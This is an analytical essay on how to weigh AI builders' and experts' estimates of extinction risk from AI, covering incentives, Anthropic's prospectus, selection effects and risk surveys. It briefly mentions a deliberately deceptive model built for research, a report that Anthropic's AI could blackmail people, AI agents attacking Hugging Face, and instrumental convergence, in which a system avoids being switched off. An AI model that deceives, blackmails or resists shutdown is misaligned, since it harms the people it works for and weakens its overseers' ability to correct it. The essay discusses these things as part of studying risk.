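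Commercial incentives work badly for preventing extinction. A company has good commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures, because it pays for them. It has much weaker reasons to prevent a rare failure that kills everyone, because most of the loss would fall on people who own none of its shares, and no customers would be left to penalize it. Suppose going faster adds $100 billion to Nvidia's value and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. The shareholders' expected financial loss is a thousandth of $4 trillion, or $4 billion, so on financial grounds alone they should go faster. The expected loss of life is eight million people. Anthropic relies on the same hope as Huang when it writes in its prospectus that "the market will reward" safe AI, and the same objection applies.

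Amodei believes that AI companies are usually tempted to reassure people. In September he said that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the technology's risks (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). If he is right, readers should discount the industry's reassurances more heavily than its warnings. But his statement also makes him look more honest than the rest of the industry.

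None of this shows that Huang is insincere. In November 2023, long before the quarrel with Anthropic, he told a New Yorker writer that he had never worried about the technology. He has also spoken against his own interest. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and those laboratories are among his largest customers. He seems not to expect it to come to that, so he risked little by saying it. Still, wishful thinking is a better explanation than lying, because after three decades building his company, he would find it very painful to conclude that its products might help to kill everyone.

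Outside commentators have interests too, usually in status. Critics who predict doom sell books and raise donations for their institutes, and those who mock the predictions get invited to speak and offer reassurance. LeCun's company develops an alternative to large language models, so he benefits when people believe those models are a dead end. Academics with tenure have less money at stake than Huang or Amodei, but they have reputations to defend, and a professor who has said the same thing for ten years will find it hard to say the opposite.

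### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is an unusual case of a builder discussing extinction while facing legal penalties for misleading people. In the public version, filed in late October 2026, the company writes that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It gives no probability or date for these risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, notes that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

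American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose what might go wrong. Investors who lose money can sue over an important risk the company left out, but they are unlikely to sue because it listed one too many, so lawyers tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. A sentence about extinction in Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of what its directors believe. A director might sign the disclosure on a lawyer's advice whether they put the risk at one in 10,000 or at 25 percent.

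The law does not dictate the wording, however. Wang and Soni report that SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI laboratory, sold shares under the same rules a few months earlier and gave 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus (14 percent) to risk factors. In the draft of Anthropic's prospectus that they reviewed, risk factors took up 80 of 261 pages (31 percent). They add that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic probably said more than it had to, which is modest evidence that somebody there takes the risk seriously.

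After reading Anthropic's IPO filing closely, Zvi thinks the company plays the danger down "quite a lot". He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and tries to sound like a normal company. Anthropic does write that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. But reporting that some of its staff are worried doesn't mean the company agrees with them.

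If Zvi's reading is correct, it counts against the marketing theory. Investors use a prospectus to decide how much to pay for shares, so anyone who thought that talk of extinction raised the price would have put it in the founders' letter and repeated it often. Anthropic openly advertises the power of its technology, describing AI in that letter as a way to "harness cognition itself", but it is much more reserved about extinction. The contrast with Amodei's 25 percent is also a reason for unease, because it suggests that he and his colleagues either overstate the risk on stage or understate it to investors.

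### How much a statement reveals

A warning is evidence that the speaker believes it only to the extent that he would be less likely to give it if he didn't. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a speaker believes his statement. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply those odds by the ratio in the table below. The percentages are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Statement | Chance of making it if he believes it | Chance if he doesn't | Ratio | Probability that he believes it |
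|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder warns, where warnings are pure marketing | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% |
| Builder warns, where some would do so insincerely | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Builder resigns in protest and gives up shares | 3% | 0.1% | 30 | 97% |
| Chip supplier says there is no danger | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Chip supplier warns of extinction | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |

Few people who believe the risk is high resign over it, but everyone else is thirty times less likely to resign, so a resignation is strong evidence of belief. A chip supplier's reassurance is weak evidence, because he would probably give it either way. If Huang said that AI might kill everyone, people would be right to give that far more weight than they gave his estimate of zero. Amodei asked in 2025 for "more people willing to go against their interest", and what such people say deserves attention for the same reason.

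A second calculation shows how unreliable even sincere warnings can be. The danger counts as "serious" here if someone who knew everything relevant would put the risk at 10 percent or more. Suppose the reader gives that a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that 70 percent of builders believe the danger is serious if it is, and that 45 percent believe so even if it isn't, because the work attracts worried people. On average, half of all builders then believe the danger is serious, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the facts affect who warns only through what builders believe.

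If the reader knew that a builder really believed in the danger, the chance that the danger is serious would rise from 20 percent to 0.14 / 0.5, or 28 percent. If the reader knew that he did not, it would fall to 0.06 / 0.5, or 12 percent. The ordinary warning in the table leaves a 75 percent chance that the belief is real, so the chance of serious danger after it is 0.75 × 28% + 0.25 × 12%, or 24 percent. Proof that the builder means what he says would therefore add only four points.

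The share of builders who would believe in the danger even if it weren't serious, 45 percent here, matters much more. If it were only 10 percent, a sincere belief would raise the reader's estimate to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or 64 percent. A reader would learn more by asking how easily an honest person in the builders' position, or in Huang's, could be wrong than by asking whether they are lying, which is the main subject of the public argument about builders' motives.

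### Who ends up speaking

Selection can push that 45 percent up or down. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build a company that put safety first. People who shared their fears had good reason to join them. Hubinger was already there in 2023, training a deliberately deceptive model to see whether standard methods could remove the deception. The journalist Kevin Roose visited around that time and, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called dread "a dominant theme" and compared himself to a food writer whose hosts talked only about food poisoning. Many of these people were already worried when they arrived, rather than becoming worried by watching models from the inside.

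Marks remarked that more senior employees are more concerned. People may grow more worried as they learn more, or the early recruits may have been the most worried and have since become senior. An outsider could tell the difference only by knowing what each of them thought when they joined.

Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone may refuse to work at a laboratory, or may leave, as Coxon did. Many capable engineers who improve search results or design chips never consider the question, and nobody asks them for a probability.

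A hypothetical field of 1,000 engineers shows how large the effects can be. Of these, 100 put the risk at 50 percent, 300 at 10 percent and 600 at 1 percent, so the average is 8.6 percent. Each laboratory below hires 100 of these engineers, and nobody changes their estimate.

| Group | Say 50% | Say 10% | Say 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 100 | 300 | 600 | 8.6% |
| Laboratory that attracts the worried | 30 | 60 | 10 | 21.1% |
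| Laboratory that the most worried avoid | 0 | 40 | 60 | 4.6% |
| The first laboratory after 20 of the most worried resign | 10 | 60 | 10 | 13.9% |

The two laboratories' average estimates differ by a factor of more than four, though both hired from the same field and have the same evidence. The effect of the resignations is just as misleading. When the most frightened employees resign, the first laboratory's average falls by a third, and a newspaper might report that insiders were growing calmer.

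Only some insiders speak in public, which adds another selection effect. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi, and only a handful had publicly supported Coxon's account by name. Journalists seek out people with something alarming or defiant to say, and a researcher who thinks the risk is about 1 percent has little reason to post about it. But employees who are more frightened than Hubinger may also keep quiet, out of loyalty or fear for their jobs, so it isn't obvious whether the silent employees are more or less worried than those who speak. Similar problems arise over who answers surveys.

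Selection is easier to rule out when someone changes their mind towards a view their position doesn't favour. Coxon is a partial example. He worked on pretraining, which attracts people who want to make models more capable, so a safety team's hiring doesn't explain his fear. But he became famous because he resigned, and the public hears much less about pretraining researchers who looked at the same models and felt fine. Huang was selected too, in a way. Someone convinced that AI would end the world probably wouldn't have spent the last decade building the world's largest supplier of AI chips, so his optimism is unsurprising.

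### Testimony and argument

The chart that accompanies Leiss and Smith's book marks people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. Simon Fraser University adds that this is "not an accusation of dishonesty". An interest makes a speaker's word weaker evidence even if he is honest, because his word is evidence only to the extent that it depends on the facts. A reader who uses Hubinger's or Huang's number without the reasoning behind it is relying on the speaker, and should give the number less weight because of the speaker's interest.

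An argument is different, because a reader can examine it without trusting the person who made it. Carlsmith's six steps would be just as strong if someone else had written them. Huang thinks existing laws are enough to hold AI companies to account. A lawyer can test that opinion by asking who would be liable if an AI agent caused a death, and the answer doesn't depend on Huang's financial stake. Amodei made a similar point when critics called his company's approach safety theatre. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that people can already verify some of his claims, while others depend on the future.

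Motives still matter when an argument relies on facts that only the speaker can see. If Anthropic argues from an unpublished test, readers have to trust that the test happened as described and that the company did not leave out others with less striking results. Interested parties also choose which arguments to publish. Even if every argument in Nvidia's speeches is sound, someone who heard only those speeches would end up with too low an estimate of the risk, and someone who read only resignation letters would end up with too high an estimate.

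## What surveys of each group show

Reporters quoted Hubinger, Huang and the others because they were prominent or had something striking to say. To learn how common their opinions are, researchers have to choose a group first and then question its members. Several teams have done this since 2023, and the median answer has ranged from 2 percent to about 50 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in whom they asked and how they worded the question. None of them surveyed the staff of frontier laboratories as a separate group.

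### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The figure people quote most often for AI researchers is a 5 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. It comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

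Almost every respondent answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, they had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three wordings of this second question, which differed in the cause or the deadline.

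| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run result is "extremely bad", assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

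The answers to the question in the top row have a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and a newspaper could honestly report either figure. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. For example, ten invented answers of 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent have the same median and mean as the real ones. The median is the better guide to a typical researcher, but it doesn't show the three in ten who are seriously alarmed.

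The researchers' actual answers were just as scattered. Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and reports, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. At least one researcher in twenty therefore answered zero, even without Huang's 2030 deadline. Almost half gave at least 10 percent, so Hubinger's estimate would not have stood out either, although his covered only extinction and a single decade.

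The wide spread of estimates also limits what anyone can conclude from the median. Even if the true risk were 5 percent, most of these researchers would be badly wrong. Grace and her colleagues make the same point, and they note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### How the wording changes the answer

The question about control produced a higher median than the general one. This is illogical, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means less than 1 percent of the time. In 2022 the medians were also 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the one about control. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than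 the general category it belongs to, presumably because they can picture it, and AI researchers seem to do the same.

Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference to the estimates. Respondents may think that nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they may not have considered the date.

Questions about timing produced much larger effects. Respondents estimated a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A risk estimate derived from one date would be very different from an estimate derived from the other.

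Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from the researchers who ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. In a related study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". This suggests that some people who say 5 percent may only mean "unlikely".

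Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, doubts that this explains her results. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't. If a little reflection on rare events lowered people's estimates, they should give lower ones. Her first argument is a good one for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. But it doesn't show that they would still answer 5 percent if asked in a different format, and nobody has tried the "1 in X" version on them.

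### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not all AI researchers expect. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

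Dietterich is right that the question about long-run results contains this assumption, so its 5 percent is a conditional estimate. But the three questions about extinction do not state it, and their medians were at least as high. The complaint about missing mechanisms is harder to answer. The median doubled when the researchers named a mechanism, loss of control, so a survey that asked about several mechanisms separately might well produce a different total.

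Grace replied to the magazine that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In her later defence, she added that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this. The survey is excellent for that purpose. She did not claim much more for it, and wrote that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

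Grace also concedes that the question combined extinction with "disempowerment", which most headlines missed. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5 percent. The survey therefore doesn't show how likely the typical AI researcher considers Hubinger's event, the death of all humans.

### The 85 percent who did not reply

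The survey had a 15 percent response rate. If everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5 percent, only about one in twelve of the people invited would share the majority view of those who replied. That assumption is extreme, but ruling it out would take evidence about who replied and why.

Grace has a fair amount of evidence that worried people were not overrepresented among respondents. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over it. Even if the missing 5 percent were the least worried, and others who were just as unworried had skipped the later extinction question, the medians would still be 5 percent. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the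 social effects of very advanced AI. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about extinction, and their median was also 5 percent, compared with 9 percent among people who had thought about those effects a lot.

(The 2024 version of the paper also contains a table in which 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34 percent of the others. That can't be right, since another table in the same paper puts the median at 5 percent for both groups.)

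Some bias remains in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply than average, and their median was 10 percent, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, so a representative sample might be slightly more worried. AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part, though Grace estimates that they made up at most a tenth of respondents. In the 2024 round she asked people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only twelve did, and two gave reasons like Dietterich's, including a wish not to draw attention to long-term risks.

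Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she rarely answers emails from strangers. She told Scientific American that busy senior people would be missing and that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025) reports that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. That finding answers her point about senior people reasonably well, but not her point about ethicists.

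Critics also note that AI Impacts has taken money from organisations that campaign on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find and that she spent about $100,000 of it paying respondents to reduce bias. Surveys by other teams found somewhat different results. The journal version lists a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers whose median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Judging by both results, only a minority of researchers expect an extinction-level catastrophe, but a large part of the field takes the risk seriously.

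### The missing 2024 round and some stray quartiles

The 2023 answers are three years old and come from the first year after ChatGPT's launch. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The AI Impacts blog listed none in January 2026, and none seem to have appeared since.

People sometimes quote quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for AI researchers, which would mean that a quarter answered 1 percent or less, half answered 10 or less and three quarters answered 25 or less. These numbers don't fit any of the three extinction questions from 2023. The middle half of the answers would span 24 points, but the actual spans were 19, 29 and 19.9. The numbers don't fit the three questions combined either. The combined median must be below 10, because only about 47 percent of all the answers were 10 percent or higher.

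The quartiles probably don't come from a December 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data either. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers about when machines will be able to do all human tasks or jobs, not the answers about extinction. The quartiles could come from the unpublished 2024 round. Until someone shows where they come from, the published medians of 5 and 10 percent are the ones to use.

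### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London avoided Dietterich's objection by not mentioning extinction. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam's autumn 2025 article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3 percent named existential risk, and that the share was the same in universities and companies. The most common worry was malicious use (11 percent), followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). Another 4 percent worried about alignment and control, which many safety researchers would count as the same fear at an earlier stage.

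Grace puts the response rate at 4 percent for a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which seems from its size to be this one. She was defending her own survey against a rival, but if her figure is right, nonresponse is a bigger concern for the London team's survey than for hers.

Karanam concludes that talk of extinction misrepresents what AI researchers care about. That is fair as a description of their main worries. But the 3 percent is the share of researchers who named extinction when each could name only what worried them *most*, so it is not a probability and doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 10 percent chance and all think a flood of fake news is certain. If they all name fake news, the share naming extinction is zero, though their median probability is 10 percent. Conversely, someone who gives extinction a chance of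 one in a thousand might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

The London result and the AI Impacts result could therefore both be true of the same people. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of those asked said AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5 percent.

### What researchers know about the arguments

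For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, or about 10 percent. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas, but did not give probabilities.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. A system designed to cure diseases and another designed to make money would both do better if nobody switched them off and they had more computers. Carlsmith's argument about power depends on this idea, so a researcher who has never encountered it has not fully considered the standard case for extinction risk.

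Of the AI researchers surveyed, 21 percent knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's summary says that only 21 percent had heard of it, and people usually quote that version, which understates how many had. Most of the sample still knew too little about the concept to judge it, which supports Ballantyne's warning about experts who speak outside their field.

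On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the groups were small. Field's percentages are consistent with 86 people having stated their occupation, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

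Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about the subject. Field's own experiment is a better test. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random, three of which warned about advanced technology. Their opinions barely moved, whichever text they read. A few pages can't replace a serious education in the subject, but the result gives little support to the idea that explaining the danger to sceptics would change their minds.

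### Groups that select themselves

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, and they ranged from 5 to 95 percent overall.

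The median estimate among people who have made existential risk their career is five times that of the AI researchers, which is roughly what one would expect given that choice of career. One critic of the survey said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and had then given them memos arguing for it. An organiser replied that many would have formed their opinions long before.

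Another problem with the 25 percent is that the question doesn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from effects of new technology such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Most of them surely had AI in mind, but 25 percent is an upper limit on their median for AI, and their median for extinction by AI could be well below that.

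*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a public discussion of the risk at Harvard. Before it began, they answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and their median was higher, in the band from 40 to 60 percent. They chose from bands instead of typing a number, and the question asked about "unimpeded" AI progress, which may have raised their answers. But the main reason for the difference is probably that people who aren't worried about extinction are less likely to attend such an event.

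In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland led the study behind Scribner's figure of 21.5 percent for catastrophic harm by 2030. The study used a different method, called Delphi, in which experts answer a set of questions, see how the rest of the group answered, and then answer again. This lets them correct misunderstandings and learn from each other, but it also makes their agreement in the final round weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who hadn't seen each other's answers.

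### The expert panel of 2026

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) new questions every few months. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

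| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 happen to match those in the earlier invented example of a conditional estimate, so the overall risk is again about 4 percent if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and 8 percent if it has three in four. (This ignores anything between slow and rapid, and medians don't combine quite so neatly, but it is close enough for estimates this rough.)

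These answers are the best available comparison for Hubinger's estimate, and they are much lower. If the risk the experts estimate rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, their median for September 2036 is about 2 percent, even with rapid progress. Hubinger gives more than 10 percent for the same date, and for a worse outcome, the death of everyone rather than of one person in ten. The experts answered before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so some may have raised their estimates since, but they would have had to multiply them by five or more to agree with him.

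They don't agree with Huang either. Even their figure for 2030 with rapid progress is a 1 percent chance that more than 800 million people die within a few years, a risk few people would treat as zero.

In this summary, the Forecasting Research Institute reports superforecasters' medians only for less severe events. Superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent to extinction by AI before 2100, while AI experts gave 3 percent. The two groups seem to agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but disagree about whether it could kill nearly everyone. The summary doesn't divide the experts by profession, so readers can't tell whether those who work at AI companies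 are more worried than the academics.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey | When | Who answered | What they answered | Result | Comparable with the main 2023 question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 AI researchers (15% response) | Probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% | This is the main question |
| Field | Published February 2025 | 111 experts (about 10% response) | Agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% agree | No, not a probability |
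| University College London, in Karanam | Published autumn 2025 | 3,718 AI researchers (apparently 4% response) | Greatest worry about AI | 3% name existential risk | No, not a probability |
| Queensland Delphi study | Late 2025 | Invited experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 2025–2030 | 21.5%, apparently a mean | No, milder event and shorter period |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% | Nearly, but AI not mentioned |
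| Harvard audience, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Published March 2026 | People at a public event | Nearly the 2023 question, with "unimpeded" progress | Median in the 40–60% band | Nearly, but answered in bands |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | No, deaths only, and conditional |

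Only the summit attendees and the Harvard audience answered something close to the 2023 question, and both groups had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The gap between their medians and the researchers' 5 percent is therefore better evidence of who attends such events than of how opinion has changed since 2023.

### No survey of laboratory staff

People in industry don't look more worried than academics in the surveys that separate the two. Both groups had a median of 5 percent in 2023, both named existential risk 3 percent of the time in the London survey, and Field's 14 industry participants were slightly more sceptical than the academics. But "industry" includes engineers at banks as well as researchers at OpenAI.

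A difference between laboratory staff and everyone else could easily disappear in such a category. Suppose a tenth of the industry respondents worked at frontier laboratories and all answered 50 percent. Removing them would shift the median to the answer now at the 45th percentile of the whole group. In the full 2023 sample, Grace notes, the answer at that percentile is 5 percent, the same as the median. The laboratory staff could therefore have given estimates ten times as high as their colleagues' median without changing the group's median.

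An older poll of people working on long-term AI risk recorded where they worked. Some respondents named OpenAI, none named DeepMind, and others left the question blank. The median answers to its two questions were 20 and 30 percent. Because everyone polled worked on AI risk, the results can't show what the engineers who train the models think.

So nobody knows whether Hubinger's estimate is typical of Anthropic, let alone of builders in general. Coxon and Marks may be right that their colleagues are frightened, but they were describing people they knew and gave no numbers. The evidence shows that some builders put the risk above 10 percent, not that builders in general do. These surveys also didn't separate out the staff of chip companies, so nobody knows whether Huang's engineers share his confidence.

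A proper survey would not be difficult. About 385 answers from a random sample of laboratory staff would be enough to estimate the share who put the risk above 10 percent to within five percentage points. At the 2023 response rate of 15 percent, researchers would need to write to fewer than 2,600 of the 14,000 to 17,000 people that Wang's guess implies. The answers would have to be anonymous, and there should be separate questions about extinction and disempowerment. Researchers should also ask people what they do, when they joined and what they believed at the time. Otherwise, a high median could simply mean that the laboratories hire people who are already afraid.

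## Forecasting records and what they show

Only forecasts whose outcomes are now known can show whether the people who build AI models are good at predicting AI. A survey of laboratory staff would show only what they believe. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, but many of the people who estimate its risk have also predicted test scores, prices and dates, and researchers have begun to check how accurate those predictions were. If the most accurate forecasters also agreed about extinction, that would be a good reason to listen to them.

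### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before giving their last answers.

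The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They couldn't wait until 2100 to score questions about that year, so for those they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard, as long as they expect the others to do the same, but a forecaster who is right about the outcome still earns nothing if they misjudge the others' answers.

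The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups were furthest apart on 2030, the nearest date. The superforecasters' median was one in a million, close to Huang's zero, while the AI experts' was one in 5,000. Even the experts' median for 2050 was only about a ninth of Hubinger's estimate for 2036. Estimates also varied hugely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who didn't answer zero, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

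After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, partly blamed the format. He thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and that it stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He also found that many fellow superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

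The experts may have had their own bias. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller study, on AI risk alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Because the researchers chose both groups for their opinions, neither group's median shows what a profession thinks.

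They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, since a future in which machines permanently rule over billions of people would not count.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Arguments made during the project don't explain all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

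After the 2022 tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. That explanation fits the collaboration less well, because its participants had weeks to study the case and could summarise each other's arguments. They may still have missed part of it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the concerned group's first argument was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned position. This matters because someone who thinks survival requires many successes will start from a much higher estimate of the risk than someone who thinks extinction requires many failures.

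Most of the work went into looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, preferably by 2030. The researchers judged a crux by how far its answer would move a forecaster on average. In one of their examples, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and gives some event a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, she falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, she rises to 29.7. Weighted by their chances, the two results have to average out to her present estimate:

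0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

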